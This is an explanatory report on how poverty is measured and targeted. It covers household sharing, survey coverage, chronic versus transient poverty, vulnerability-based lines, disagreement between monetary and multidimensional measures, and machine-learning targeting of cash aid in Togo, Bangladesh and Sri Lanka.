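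Results also depend on which good the researchers use. A man's estimated share was 36% based on spending on transport and 42% based on spending on adult goods. Estimates based on food spending were too low for children. *OLS estimation of the intra household distribution of expenditure* proposes a simpler way of calculating the shares, but its estimates of children's shares were off by 12 to 18 percentage points when Palacios-Lopez and colleagues used it with clothing data. A good result in Bangladesh also does not show that the method works in Africa, where families are often larger and most of the world's poor children live.

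### People whom the surveys never reach

Even perfect data on sharing would leave out people who don't live in an ordinary household. Statistical offices usually draw their samples from lists of homes, so they miss people sleeping rough and, in most cases, residents of prisons, care homes, hospitals and barracks. Nomadic families and people in refugee camps are often missing too, and interviewers may avoid areas with fighting. Surveys may also miss live-in servants because they aren't listed as family members.

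Leaving people out of a household survey can have little effect on the headline poverty rate but a large effect on the measured number in the deepest poverty. In a country of a million people, for example, a survey might cover 990,000, of whom 10% are poor and 2%, or 19,800, are below half the poverty line. If the other 10,000 are all homeless with almost no income, the true poverty rate is 10.9%, but 29,800 people are below half the line, about 50% more than the survey's count.

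Most of these measures would work for homeless people if interviewers could find them, since an income line or a list of necessities applies to them too. People in institutions are harder to include. A care-home resident may have only a little pocket money, so an income line would place her among the country's poorest people even though she has meals, heating and nursing. A prisoner may have all of these but almost no control over his day. For both, Doyal and Gough's questions about health and autonomy are more useful than asking how much money they have.

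## Poverty over time and the risk of falling into it

Even a survey that reached everyone and recorded exactly what each person consumed would describe only one period. Two countries could both report a poverty rate of 20% for five years in a row, although in one the same fifth of the population was poor every year and in the other everyone was poor for one year out of the five. The annual rates alone would not show which country had people who stayed poor throughout.

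To distinguish lasting poverty from temporary poverty, researchers need a panel, a survey that returns to the same households. Economists call the first kind chronic and the second transient, but they disagree about how to classify a household that has both good and bad years.

### Classifying the same five years in two ways

The spells method counts how often a household is below the line, and treats it as chronically poor if that happens often enough. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, gives the example of two periods out of four. The components method averages a household's consumption over all the years before comparing it with the line. Jyotsna Jalan and Martin Ravallion, who developed this method, define chronic poverty as whatever poverty would remain if the household consumed its average amount every year. The rest is transient. With the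 squared poverty gap, this gives

transient poverty = average of the yearly squared shortfalls − squared shortfall of average consumption

The table applies both methods to two invented households, with a poverty line of 3.00 a day. Under the spells method, a household counts as chronically poor if it is below the line in at least three years out of five.

| | Household A | Household B |
|---|---|---|
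| Consumption in each year | 2.40, 2.70, 5.80, 2.40, 2.70 | 3.10, 3.10, 1.20, 1.50, 3.10 |
| Years below the line | 4 | 2 |
| Average consumption | 3.20 | 2.40 |
| Spells method | Chronically poor | Not chronically poor |
| Chronic component | 0 | 0.040 |
| Transient component | 0.020 | 0.082 |

Household A is poor in four years out of five, but one excellent harvest lifts its average above the line, so it has no chronic poverty under the components method. Household B is usually just above the line, but two disastrous years pull its average well below.

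The handbook points out that using an average treats income in one period as a perfect substitute for income in any other. That would be reasonable if household A could store or save part of its good harvest and live on 3.20 every year, but not if it had nowhere safe to keep the surplus.

Duclos, Araar and Giles (2006), in *Chronic and Transient Poverty*, object that one good year can cancel out years of severe poverty. They calculate chronic poverty from the shortfalls themselves. Household A's average shortfall is 0.12 of the line. Because its shortfalls vary, they are as bad, on the squared measure, as a constant shortfall of √0.02, or 0.141. Duclos and colleagues would count only the difference of 0.021 as transient, so about 85% of household A's poverty becomes chronic instead of none of it. They applied both approaches to about 17 years of data from China and got very different splits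 between chronic and transient poverty.

The spells method needs a rule for who counts as chronically poor. In *A Class of Chronic Poverty Measures* (2007), James Foster, who also co-developed the FGT measures, uses a duration cut-off, the minimum share of the time that a person must spend below the poverty line. The method then applies the usual poverty-gap formulas to the people who pass both the poverty-line and duration tests. Its headcount form multiplies the share of people who are chronically poor by the average share of the time they spend in poverty, much as the Multidimensional Poverty Index multiplies incidence by intensity. Household B's two terrible years count in full with a cut-off of 40% but not at all with a cut-off of 60%, and the method gives no basis for choosing between the two.

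### How much poverty passes

Jalan and Ravallion (1996), in *Transient poverty in rural China*, applied the components method to 5,000 households over six years and found that half of the squared poverty gap was transient. There was little transient poverty among the chronically poorest and more among people near the line. Targeting aid based only on households' current consumption would have tripled the cost of ending chronic poverty, because much of the money would have gone to families having a bad year. Jalan and Ravallion thought this strengthened the case for paying everyone. But the extra spending is wasteful only if the government is not concerned about temporary poverty.

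The usual advice is to reduce chronic poverty with schooling, land and other assets, and transient poverty with insurance. In 1996 Jalan and Ravallion saw little need for separate policies, since more secure harvests and more physical and human capital seemed likely to reduce both kinds. But using different statistical methods in *Is transient poverty different?*, Jalan and Ravallion (2000) found that the common causes of poverty in rural China explained transient poverty poorly. Some factors that affected transient poverty had no effect on chronic poverty, or had the opposite effect. A government could therefore succeed in reducing chronic poverty and still have much transient poverty.

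Annual figures hide movement too, because they average consumption over the year. A family that lives on 2.40 a day for six lean months and 4.00 a day for the six months after the harvest averages 3.20, so it is not counted as poor against a line of 3.00 a day. Merfeld and Morduch (2024), in *Poverty at Higher Frequency*, studied this using monthly records of 945 rural Indian households over at least four years. Based on yearly spending, 29% of people were poor, but people spent 37% of all months below the line. Among households that were not poor over the year, 47% were poor for at least one month, and these households accounted for 35% of all the months of poverty. Even households that spent one and a half times the poverty line over the year were below it in about 24% of months.

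Some moves across the poverty line are small. About 35% of the sample had yearly spending within 25% of the line, so a modest change could move them across it. Large purchases can also make a household look rich one month and poor the next, but when Merfeld and Morduch spread the cost of durable goods over a year, the monthly poverty rate was still 19% above the yearly one. The squared poverty gap was 48% higher when they calculated it by month, which small movements around the line would not explain. The villages are not a random sample of rural India, and the study dropped 581 households with too few months of data, which were poorer than the rest.

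The same problem affects official poverty rates. Statistical agencies in poorer countries usually visit each household once and ask about its recent food consumption. If they spread the visits evenly over the year, each household's answers reflect one random season, and the resulting poverty rate approximates the average share of the year that people spend in poverty, not the share of people who are poor over the year as a whole. Merfeld and Morduch cite a review in which 42% of surveys worked this way. Another 47% interviewed households once during only part of the year, so their poverty rates measure neither share properly. The World Bank's global count relies on national surveys like these and presumably combines rates that measure different things.

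Merfeld and Morduch (2025), in *What will it mean to end poverty?*, give national figures for Jordan from a 2010 survey that recorded the same households every quarter. Over the year 14.4% of people were poor, but 33% were poor in at least one quarter and only 6.4% in all four. In the Indian villages, households whose yearly spending had risen above the poverty line were still below it for more than five months of the year on average. Merfeld and Morduch call poverty that returns every lean season "chronically transient". The components method would class it as transient however many years it recurred.

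### Errors that look like movement

Errors in panel surveys can look like real changes in consumption. Suppose a family consumes 3.20 a day every year, but the survey records 2.88 one year and 3.52 the next, an error of 10% each way. The data wrongly show a family that was poor and then escaped poverty. The components method counts all of this false poverty as transient, so such errors make poverty look more temporary than it is. Duclos and colleagues say that these errors are typically difficult to correct.

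Merfeld and Morduch tested whether the monthly ups and downs in their data were real by using them to predict people's weight and height. A measure that took account of the months spent in poverty predicted both better than yearly spending did. If the ups and downs were mainly errors in the data, including them should not have improved the predictions. This is fairly good evidence that much of the variation was real, at least in these villages, but it does not show exactly how much.

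Having only a few years of data, by contrast, tends to overstate chronic poverty. Take a family whose long-run average is exactly at the poverty line of 3.00, so that it has no chronic poverty. Over two unlucky years its average may be 2.70, and the components method will record some chronic poverty. Over two lucky years it may be 3.30, but the method cannot record less than zero, so the errors don't cancel out. Duclos and colleagues found this bias relatively easy to correct.

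### Looking at what people own

*The economics of poverty traps and persistent poverty* (Carter and Barrett, 2006) uses a household's assets to separate structural poverty, which is deep-rooted, from temporary poverty. Suppose two families both live on 2.40 a day this year, so a consumption survey would treat them alike. One has land and animals that would normally support 3.50 a day, but lost most of a harvest to illness. The other has so little that it could expect only 2.40 even in an ordinary year.

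Assets may also have a threshold. Suppose a family needs eight cattle to live on what the herd produces and still replace the animals that die, and a family with fewer has to sell calves to eat. Over time, a family with nine will build up its herd and a family with seven will lose it, although they started out almost equally well off. Economists call this a poverty trap. If such thresholds exist, they would be a good place for a poverty line, because people's prospects would change there.

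Poverty traps would also make temporary help more valuable, because one bad year could push a family below the threshold permanently. Jalan and Ravallion (2002), in *Household Income Dynamics in Rural China*, looked for a trap and found no sign of one, although poorer households took longer to recover from a bad year. In a 2013 review, *The Economics of Poverty Traps and Persistent Poverty*, Barrett and Carter concede that traps are hard to identify in data. They recommend looking for behaviour that would make sense only if there were a trap, such as a hungry family refusing to sell an animal because they could never recover from the loss.

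The US National Bureau of Economic Research's *Program Report* on development economics (2026) describes an Indian programme that gave very poor households a productive asset. After ten years, recipients were earning about 35% more than similar households that had received nothing, and the gap was widening, which is consistent with the asset having lifted them over a threshold for escaping poverty. But the households without the asset had more than tripled their earnings since the early months of the programme, so they can hardly have been trapped in poverty. The gap in the share of households with adequate food also narrowed, from about 20 percentage points in the seventh year to 10 in the tenth. The evidence that giving poor people assets can have lasting benefits is stronger than the evidence that they must reach a particular threshold.

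### The probability of being poor later

Chronic poverty measures describe the past, but a family deciding whether to buy a cow or keep a child in school has to consider the future. Vulnerability to poverty is the probability that a person will be below the poverty line at a later date, whether or not they are poor now. Chaudhuri, Jalan and Suryahadi (2002), in *Assessing household vulnerability to poverty from cross-sectional data*, proposed a way to estimate it from a single survey, because surveys that follow the same households over time are rare in poor countries.

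Their method uses information such as a household's size, schooling and work to predict what it is likely to consume. It then uses the differences between actual and predicted consumption among similar households to estimate how uncertain that prediction is. If consumption follows the usual skewed pattern, in which its logarithm has a bell-shaped distribution, the estimate is

probability of being poor = Φ((ln z − ln m)/σ)

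Here z is the poverty line, m is the household's median expected consumption, σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of its consumption, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. With a line of 3.00, a median of 3.60 and σ of 0.4, the term in brackets is −0.182/0.4 = −0.46, and the probability is 32%. If σ is 0.2, the term is −0.91 and the probability is 18%, so steadier consumption nearly halves the household's risk even though the median is the same.

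Greater uncertainty can lower the estimated probability of poverty. If a household's median consumption is 2.80, the probability is 63% when σ is 0.2 but 57% when σ is 0.4, because more variation gives a household that expects to be poor a better chance of escaping. If the median is 3.00, equal to the poverty line, the probability is 50% whatever σ is. An analyst who calls a household vulnerable when its probability of being poor in the coming year is above 50% is therefore only testing whether its median consumption is below the line, and σ does not affect the result.

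Pritchett, Suryahadi and Sumarto (2000), in *Quantifying vulnerability to poverty*, avoid this by considering a longer period. They call a household vulnerable if it has a 50% or greater chance of being poor at least once in the near future. If the household with a median of 3.60 faces the same independent risk in each of three years, its chance of at least one poor year is 69% when σ is 0.4 and 45% when σ is 0.2, so it is vulnerable only when its consumption is less steady. Using two Indonesian panels, they found that if the line was set to make 20% of households poor, roughly 30 to 50% were vulnerable.

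The single-survey method treats differences between similar households as if they were changes in one household's living standard over time. Suppose two neighbours have the same schooling and the same amount of land, but one has better soil, so one family lives on 3.00 every year and the other on 4.30. Neither faces any risk, yet the method would count the gap between them as uncertainty for both. It would also miss a shock that hits every household at once. Chaudhuri and colleagues used an Indonesian survey from December 1998, in the middle of the Asian financial crisis, when one year's data were an especially poor guide to the next.

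Ethan Ligon and Laura Schechter used simulated data, where they knew the true risks, to compare several methods of estimating the risk of poverty. An estimator that Chaudhuri proposed in 2001 did best when economic conditions were stable and consumption was measured without error. Neither condition is likely to hold in a poor country's household survey, and Ligon and Schechter's own simpler estimator sometimes did better when there was measurement error.

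### An income line for economic security

Someone just above the poverty line is still at risk of falling below it. Luis Felipe Lopez-Calva, an economist who has worked at the UN Development Programme and the World Bank, argued in Americas Quarterly that there was no good conceptual reason to start the middle class at the poverty line. He wanted it to start at an income that marks a real difference in how people live, and he took that difference to be security from poverty.

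Lopez-Calva and Ortiz-Juarez (2014), in *A vulnerability approach to the definition of the middle class*, used panel data from Chile, Mexico and Peru to estimate each household's probability of falling into poverty from its characteristics. They then predicted its income from the same characteristics. The predicted income that corresponded to a 10% probability of falling into poverty was about $10 a day in 2005 PPP dollars, eight times the World Bank's extreme poverty line at the time.

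Solving the vulnerability formula for the median gives the expected consumption a household needs to keep its probability of being poor at a chosen level. This shows how such a line depends on the accepted risk. The poverty line is again 3.00.

| Accepted probability of being poor | Consumption needed, σ = 0.2 | Consumption needed, σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.55 | 4.20 |
| 10% | 3.88 | 5.01 |
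| 5% | 4.17 | 5.79 |

The 10% is a convention, and changing it to 5% or 20% moves the line by a sixth when consumption is unstable. The table also shows that no single security line suits everybody. A civil servant with a steady salary might be safe on 3.88, while a street trader needs 5.01.

Other researchers have since used vulnerability to define the middle class in countries such as South Africa. *Degrees of vulnerability to poverty* (Prieto Suarez, 2024) uses Chilean data to draw two lines instead of one, dividing people who are not poor into those with a high, moderate or low risk of falling into poverty in the next period. Only the low-risk group counts as a secure middle class. This would let a government treat high-risk and moderate-risk families differently, though it requires choosing a second risk threshold. Prieto Suarez notes that economists still do not agree on how to define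 or measure vulnerability.

### A level reached or a level kept

A government that promises a floor of 3.00 may be promising only to bring everyone up to it now, or also to keep people from falling below it later. In the first case, it can keep its promise by paying a family on 2.80 an extra 0.20. In the second, a family whose consumption varies around a median of 3.60 also has a claim, although it is not poor today.

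The government could meet that claim in two main ways. With σ at 0.4, a steady payment of about 0.84 a day would cut the family's risk of being below the floor from 32% to 10%. Insuring the family instead, by topping it up to exactly 3.00 only when it falls short, would remove the risk completely and cost about 0.21 a day on average, about a quarter as much as the steady payment.

The comparison makes the top-up look better than it would be in practice, because it assumes that officials notice every shortfall at once and measure it correctly. An agency that checks yearly income would pay nothing to a family that goes hungry each lean season and recovers after each harvest. India's safety nets have historically relied on identifying the poor and directing help to them. Desai, Barik and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Social Safety Nets in a Changing Society*, found considerable movement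 in and out of poverty between surveys in 2004–05, 2011–12 and 2022–24. A list of poor households made during one survey would, by the next, have included many that no longer needed help and left out others that had become poor.

A steady payment does not depend on anyone noticing in time, but it still leaves one in ten such families below the floor each year. A government that chose steady payments would have to decide whether those families had been unlucky or it had broken its promise to them.

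## Whether the methods identify the same people

Two lists of poor households made on the same day can differ if one is based on income and the other on what people lack. If mostly the same families appeared on both, the difference would matter little, because a government could use whichever list was cheaper to compile. The table compares the seven main methods.

| Method | What it measures | Who sets the threshold | What makes the threshold move |
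|---|---|---|---|
| International poverty line | Consumption or income per person | World Bank staff, from poor countries' national lines | New price surveys, revised national lines, countries leaving the low-income group |
| Food-based national lines | Consumption or income | Statisticians, with nutritionists | Prices, or a new food basket or allowance |
| Minimum Income Standard | Income against a full budget | Groups of ordinary people, advised by experts | Prices, opinions in the groups, what the state provides |
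| Surveys of necessities | Items people cannot afford | Survey respondents choose the items, researchers the number missing | A new list or a new vote |
| Income questions | Income | Survey respondents, through an equation | People's expectations, or the wording |
| Global MPI | Ten deprivations | OPHI and UNDP | New indicators, weights or cut-offs |
| Basic needs | Health, autonomy and what protects them | Experts, in discussion with residents | New evidence, or a country that does better than the best so far |

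### How far the lists overlap

Bradshaw and Finch (2003), in *Overlaps in Dimensions of Poverty*, applied three tests of poverty to the same people in Britain. They used the 1999 Poverty and Social Exclusion survey, which returned to about 1,300 households from an earlier national survey. People failed the income test if their household had less than 60% of median income before housing costs. They failed the necessities test if they could not afford four or more items that most of the public considered necessary. They failed the subjective test if they said their income was below what a household like theirs needed to stay out of poverty. Bradshaw and Finch set the necessities threshold at four items so that the three poverty rates would be similar. The rates were 18.8% for income, 17.2% for necessities and 19.6% for the subjective test.

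In total, 32.9% of the sample were poor on at least one test, made up of 16.8% who were poor on exactly one, 10.4% on exactly two and 5.7% on all three. Bradshaw and Finch say this is close to what unrelated tests would produce, but they seem to have calculated their expected figures by squaring and cubing the 32.9%. Multiplying the three separate rates gives 0.6% for all three tests, so the actual overlap was about nine times what unrelated tests would produce. It was still only a third of the possible maximum, since at most 17.2% of people could have been poor on all three.

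The necessities and subjective tests agreed with each other much better than either did with the income test. People who lacked necessities had 13 times the odds of feeling poor, after allowing for income, but only 2.3 times the odds of having a low income, after allowing for feeling poor. About four in ten people with low incomes were not poor by either of the other tests.

*Alternative realities?*, by Franco, Harriss-White and colleagues, compared the national poverty lines in India and Peru with direct signs of deprivation, such as adult illiteracy and children being out of school. It used a large existing data set for each country and a small survey in selected places. *Does it matter that we don't agree on the definition of poverty?* (Ruggeri Laderchi, Saith and Stewart, 2003) reports that 60% of illiterate adults and 43% of out-of-school children in India lived above the poverty line.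 In Peru the figures were 37% and 32%.

Some of the mismatch arises because the methods identify groups of different sizes. In Peru, 54% of people were below the poverty line, but only 7% of children were out of school. If children were as likely to be poor as everyone else, at least 87% of poor children would have been in school even if every child out of school was poor. In fact, 93% of poor children were in school.

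The researchers also checked whether a different poverty line would have made the methods identify the same people. It would not have helped much in India, where 33% of adults in the richest tenth were illiterate, compared with 64% in the poorest tenth. In the small surveys, local people's own rankings also differed from the results of the monetary line. In the Indian towns, 34% of the richest tenth ranked low for wellbeing. In rural Peru, 42% of people below the line did not consider themselves poor. These surveys did not use random samples, so the percentages are weak evidence about either country as a whole.

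In *Monetary and Multidimensional Poverty*, Evans, Nogales and Robson (2020) ranked 90 countries by monetary poverty and by the global MPI. The correlation between the two rankings was between 0.64 and 0.72, depending on the poverty lines, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship. Among the 30 poorest countries, the correlations were between 0.06 and 0.28, and none was statistically significant.

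They then looked at individuals in six countries, using national surveys of between 17,000 and 348,000 people. The table gives the average results, as percentages of the population, for nine combinations of poverty lines: $1.90, $3.20 or $5.50 a day with an MPI cut-off of a fifth, a third or a half. The last column is the product of the two poverty rates, which is the share of people who would be poor on both measures if the measures were unrelated.

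| Country | Poor on both | Poor on money only | Poor on MPI only | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1.6 | 11.3 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Ecuador | 3.0 | 11.2 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| Bolivia | 5.8 | 8.4 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| Ghana | 18.7 | 15.7 | 21.3 | 13.8 |
| Uganda | 34.5 | 25.5 | 13.3 | 28.7 |
| Ethiopia | 61.3 | 22.2 | 8.1 | 57.9 |

Evans and colleagues emphasise that the two measures agree about more people in the richer countries. In Brazil, the measures classify 85% of people the same way, mostly because 83.5% are poor on neither. Of the Brazilians who are poor on at least one measure, only about one in ten is poor on both, compared with two in three in Ethiopia. The Ethiopian overlap is also weak evidence that the measures identify the same people, because so many Ethiopians are poor on each measure that the two groups would overlap heavily by chance.

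Methods that identify different individuals as poor may still identify the same groups. *Who Are the World's Poor?* (2019) finds that the multidimensionally poor and the monetary poor have similar overall characteristics worldwide. In India, people from the scheduled castes and tribes were especially vulnerable to several kinds of poverty. Hick argues in *Does measuring poverty multidimensionally make a difference?* that the value of measuring several dimensions depends partly on whether the aim is to identify vulnerable individuals or vulnerable groups. A ministry choosing which communities should get a new clinic can tolerate much more mismatch between methods than an office deciding which families get a payment.

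### Why the lists differ

Survey errors are one possible reason the methods identify different people as poor. Someone who forgets to report a week's earnings may be wrongly counted as below an income line. If such errors were the main cause, most of the people identified by only one method would be close to a threshold, and they would have no particular characteristics in common.

Random error does not explain the differences between the methods well. An illiterate adult in the richest tenth of Indians is far above the poverty line. In the British survey, 36% of people with low incomes were retired, compared with 17% of those lacking necessities, and random errors would not produce such a difference. Klasen and Villalobos (2019) also call the divergence a "non-random process" in *Diverging Identification of the Poor*, their study of Chile from 1992 to 2017.

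Errors probably matter more where many people live near the poverty line. In Ethiopia, 30% of people had between $1.40 and $2.40 a day, so a small mistake could put many of them on the wrong side of $1.90. In Ecuador, only 4.4% were in that range.

The mismatch may also come from timing, because income can collapse in a week, while a family's furniture lasts for years and an adult's schooling hardly ever changes. If so, many of the people on only one list should have had a recent change in their lives. Someone who has just lost a job would have a low income but still own a good coat and a working fridge, while someone who has just found one would have a higher income but still lack such things. The lists should also become more alike when researchers average income over several years.

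Bradshaw and Finch consider this a likely cause, and it is consistent with their finding that many retired people had low incomes but lacked few necessities. But pensioners were also more likely to say that they did not want the items they lacked, which would produce the same pattern. None of the three comparisons followed households over time, so they cannot separate these explanations. *Monetary and multidimensional child poverty*, which did use repeated surveys, along with interviews in Ethiopia and Vietnam, concludes that the two kinds of poverty are linked but that neither can substitute for the other.

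The lists may also differ because one covers households and the other covers individuals, so an undernourished girl in a family with enough money may appear only on the second. If so, the mismatch should be concentrated among people who get less than an equal share of their household's resources, and it should disappear if both measures treat the household as a single unit.

This could partly explain the Indian result, in which more than half of the undernourished children lived above the poverty line. It can't explain the mismatch in the six-country study, because Evans and colleagues gave everyone in a household the same income per head and the same MPI score.

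Finally, the methods may differ because people mean different things by poverty. Even with perfect data, the methods would then identify different people, and they would disagree most where having money is a poor guide to having the things it is supposed to buy. For example, a family that is short of money can still educate its children if there is a free public school nearby. Monetary poverty was higher in Peru than in India (54% against 38%), but far fewer Peruvian children were out of school (7% against 26%).

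Housing costs have a similar effect in Britain. Bradshaw and Finch found that London had a fairly low rate of income poverty but a high rate of deprivation, probably because they measured income before rent. A Londoner with a reasonable salary and a very high rent is not poor if poverty means a low income, but may well be poor if it means being unable to afford necessities. Better data would not settle which description is right. Differences in what the methods mean by poverty explain the cases far from any threshold better than the other explanations, although timing may well contribute.

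### Requiring every test or accepting any

When methods produce different lists of poor people, a government can count only those who fail every test or anyone who fails at least one. Atkinson (2003), in *Multidimensional Deprivation*, describes this as a choice between the intersection and the union of the lists.

Suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 are poor. Each of two tests identifies 70 of them as poor and wrongly identifies 90 of the other 900, and the two tests' mistakes are unrelated.

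| Rule | Poor people identified | Poor people missed | Others wrongly included |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test only | 70 | 30 | 90 |
| Must fail both | 49 | 51 | 9 |
| Must fail at least one | 91 | 9 | 171 |

Counting people as poor only if both tests identify them removes nearly everyone wrongly included but misses half of the poor. Counting anyone identified by either test finds almost all of the poor, but about two-thirds of the people counted are not poor. Accepting either test helps less if both tend to miss the same people. If both missed the same 30 people, perhaps because neither survey reached them, the combined list would miss those 30 too.

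Ireland's official measure of consistent poverty counts people who are below the EU's 60% income line and also go without necessities they cannot afford (enforced deprivation). The *Survey on Income and Living Conditions (SILC) 2025*, from Ireland's Central Statistics Office, gives a rate of 4.7%, down from 5.0% in 2024. It puts 12.6% of people below the income line and 15.1% in deprivation. Counting everyone who met either condition would therefore have given a rate of 23.0%, almost five times as high.

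The combined test helps identify people whose difficulties are hard to dispute. It usually excludes students with low incomes and well-off parents, for example, because they don't usually count as deprived. But more than two-thirds of Irish people in enforced deprivation were above the income line in 2025, so the official poverty measure, which requires both conditions, leaves them out. The CSO reports that deprivation became more common that year among people with lower-middle incomes, most of whom the measure excludes.

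Timing can also make the measures disagree. The 2025 survey uses income from calendar year 2024, according to the CSO's *Key Findings*, but interviewers collected the data in the first seven months of 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *One in eight people at risk of poverty, says CSO*. Someone who lost a well-paid job in January 2025 and could not afford heating by June would count as deprived but not as income-poor, and so would not be in consistent poverty.

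A target based on the combined measure is also easier to meet. The Irish government wants consistent poverty to be no higher than 2%. *Survey On Income And Living Conditions 2025* (2026), by INOU, an organisation representing unemployed people, says that the rate among the unemployed is nine times that target. The government could reduce consistent poverty by raising people's incomes slightly above the line, even if they still could not afford to heat their homes, or by helping people to buy what they lack while their incomes stay below the line. If failing either test counted as poverty, neither policy would be enough on its own.

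Bradshaw and Finch favour counting how many tests a person fails, partly because people who failed all three were the least like the rest of the population. Sixty per cent of them were excluded from the labour market, compared with 30% of people with low incomes and 4% of people who passed every test. But this mostly shows that the group was worse off, and a stricter threshold on any single test would probably also have picked out people in greater difficulty. Retired people made up 36% of the income-poor but only 15% of those who failed all three tests. If some income-poor pensioners passed the other tests because they had got used to going without, the stricter rule excluded them for that reason.

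The World Bank's Multidimensional Poverty Measure counts everyone with an income below $3.00 a day as poor, but it can also count people above that line who lack education or basic infrastructure. Lara Ibarra and colleagues put the rate at 16.7% across the economies they cover, compared with 11.2% for income alone. In South Asia, the non-monetary criteria raise the rate from 5.3% to 16.4%, mainly because of poor sanitation and low levels of schooling. Only about a quarter of the people counted worldwide are deprived in money, education and infrastructure at once.

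Evans and colleagues propose adding money to the MPI as a fourth dimension, with a quarter of the weight and a poverty cut-off of a quarter, so that anyone who is poor in money or on the original MPI counts as poor. They present this as a way to avoid mismatches, but it removes them only by giving everyone on either list the same label. The result still depends on the income line. Raising it from $1.40 to $2.40 a day increases the combined poverty rate from 81% to 89% in Ethiopia and from 8.7% to 12.5% in Ecuador.

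The example of the town assumed that somebody knew who was really poor. When methods define poverty differently, there is no agreed list to check them against, and whether a rule has missed someone depends on what the government is trying to do. An illiterate shopkeeper with a good income would be wrongly included in a cash programme but is the right person for an adult literacy class. Accepting children who meet either test makes sense for a free school meal, which costs little and does no harm to a child who didn't need it. There is a stronger case for requiring both tests when a small budget has to fund large cash payments, although officials would then need another way to reach people who meet only one test and are still in serious trouble.

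## Thresholds of enough in AI systems

Governments that pay cash to poor families often have no record of what those families earn. Many therefore predict who is poor, and a few have used machine learning to do so. Researchers have also begun to set standards for AI systems themselves, such as a minimum score for how well a chatbot supports people's wellbeing.

### Predicting who is poor

The usual way to predict poverty is a proxy means test. Statisticians use a survey of a few thousand households to work out how well things that officials can check, such as roofing, schooling and possessions, predict consumption. Officials then collect only those details from everyone else and pay the families whose predicted consumption is below a cut-off. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) reports that at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use such tests. *Beyond the World Bank*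 (2024), from the Bretton Woods Project, a group critical of the Bank, traces them to Chile around 1980.

Suppose the formula starts at 2.00 a day, adds 0.80 for a metal roof and 0.50 for a motorcycle, and subtracts 0.20 for each child. A family with both items and one child scores 3.10, just above a cut-off of 3.00. If the father lost his job last month and the family now lives on 2.40, rejecting it is an exclusion error. A family with two children and neither item scores 1.60. If it lives on 3.60 because a relative abroad sends money, paying it is an inclusion error.

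The Bretton Woods Project cites a 2011 estimate by Stephen Kidd and Emily Wylde that tests in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Rwanda and Sri Lanka excluded around half of the people they were meant to reach. *Exclusion by design* calls the method inaccurate and arbitrary, and links it to a preference for low taxes and limited social spending. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank book, replies in effect that a programme too small to pay all the poor must exclude some of them anyway, and that paying fewer people who are not poor leaves more for those who are. That is right if the budget is fixed, but the critics want a larger one.

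### Togo's Novissi programme

In April 2020 the government of Togo launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme for people who had lost work in the pandemic. The government had no register of household incomes, so it first paid informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, whom it identified from the voter roll. It then worked with the charity GiveDirectly and a team of researchers to extend the programme to the rural poor. The researchers published their evaluation in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022).

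Researchers identified the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, using wealth estimates that a machine-learning model had made from satellite images. They then surveyed phone subscribers and trained a second model to predict poverty from records of phone use. The government paid the subscribers whom this model ranked as poorest.

The models ranked cantons and people, but the government chose how many cantons to include, and its budget covered 29% of the people in them. Nobody claimed that people just above the cut-off had enough, and more than half of Togo's population was below the World Bank's poverty line.

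The table shows each method's exclusion error, which is the share of the poorest 29% it would have missed. The national figures come from a simulation.

| Method | 100 poorest cantons | Whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Paying the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Paying the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Paying the poorest occupation | 59% | 48% |
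| Proxy means test with a full registry | no data | 37% |
| Choosing at random | 70% | 71% |

If a program used the phone model to allocate 290 payments among 1,000 people, about 136 would go to people among the poorest 290. The other 154 would go to people outside that group, leaving 154 of the poorest 290 without a payment. Each exclusion error comes with an inclusion error because the number of payments equals the number of people the program aims to reach.

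Aiken and colleagues report that the phone model's exclusion errors were 4 to 21% lower than those of geographic targeting, and 9 to 35% higher than those of methods that need a full registry. These are relative changes, so an error rate of 50% is 35% higher than one of 37%. The registry comparison was hypothetical, since Togo had no registry and could not have built one in time, so the phone model was a good choice among the available options.

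The error rates for the rural programme are less reliable than they look because the phone survey could not collect consumption data. The researchers instead counted people as poor according to a proxy means test, which explained about 48% of the variation in consumption. The 53% error rate therefore measures how often one prediction disagreed with another.

The model was also only one of several reasons people missed out. Applicants needed a voter card and a SIM card, and had to read well enough to register by phone. About 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register and 72% of those who tried succeeded, so fewer than three in ten voters registered. In rural areas, 71% of men had a phone but only 33% of women did. This gap matters because the studies of sharing found that a payment to a household does not reach everyone in it equally. The researchers did not find that the algorithm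 itself wrongly excluded women more often than men.

When the phone data or the model was about 18 months old, the share of payments going to the right people fell by 10 to 14%. That loss was nearly as large as the gain over geographic targeting.

### Accuracy, cost and the wrong target

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared the phone method with its main alternatives in southern Bangladesh. The researchers surveyed the consumption of about 5,000 households and asked neighbours in 180 neighbourhoods to agree on who was poorest. The proxy means test identified poor households most accurately. Phone data was much less accurate, and the neighbours' choices were the least accurate. The neighbours were more likely to pick widows and widowers, so they may have been judging something other than consumption.

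A less accurate method can get more money to the poor if it costs less to run. Suppose a government must screen 100,000 households, at 5 each for a survey or 0.20 each for phone data. With a budget of 1 million, the survey uses up half. If 63% of the remaining money reaches the poor, as with Togo's simulated proxy means test, they get 315,000. Phone data leaves 980,000, and if 50% of it reaches the poor, they get 490,000. With a budget of 10 million, the poor get more with the survey, about 6 million compared with 5 million. Using real costs and budgets, Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone data would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' programmes.

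A model can also be accurate at predicting the wrong measure of poverty. Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, trained models on phone and satellite data to find the poorest of Sri Lanka's 13,985 smallest administrative divisions. Their best model found 83% of the poorest quarter, compared with 45% for a ranking by brightness at night. But they defined the poorest divisions as those lowest on an index of assets from the 2012 census. Among larger districts, that index picked out only 17 of the 25 poorest by estimated consumption poverty, so even a model that reproduced the index perfectly would miss the other eight.

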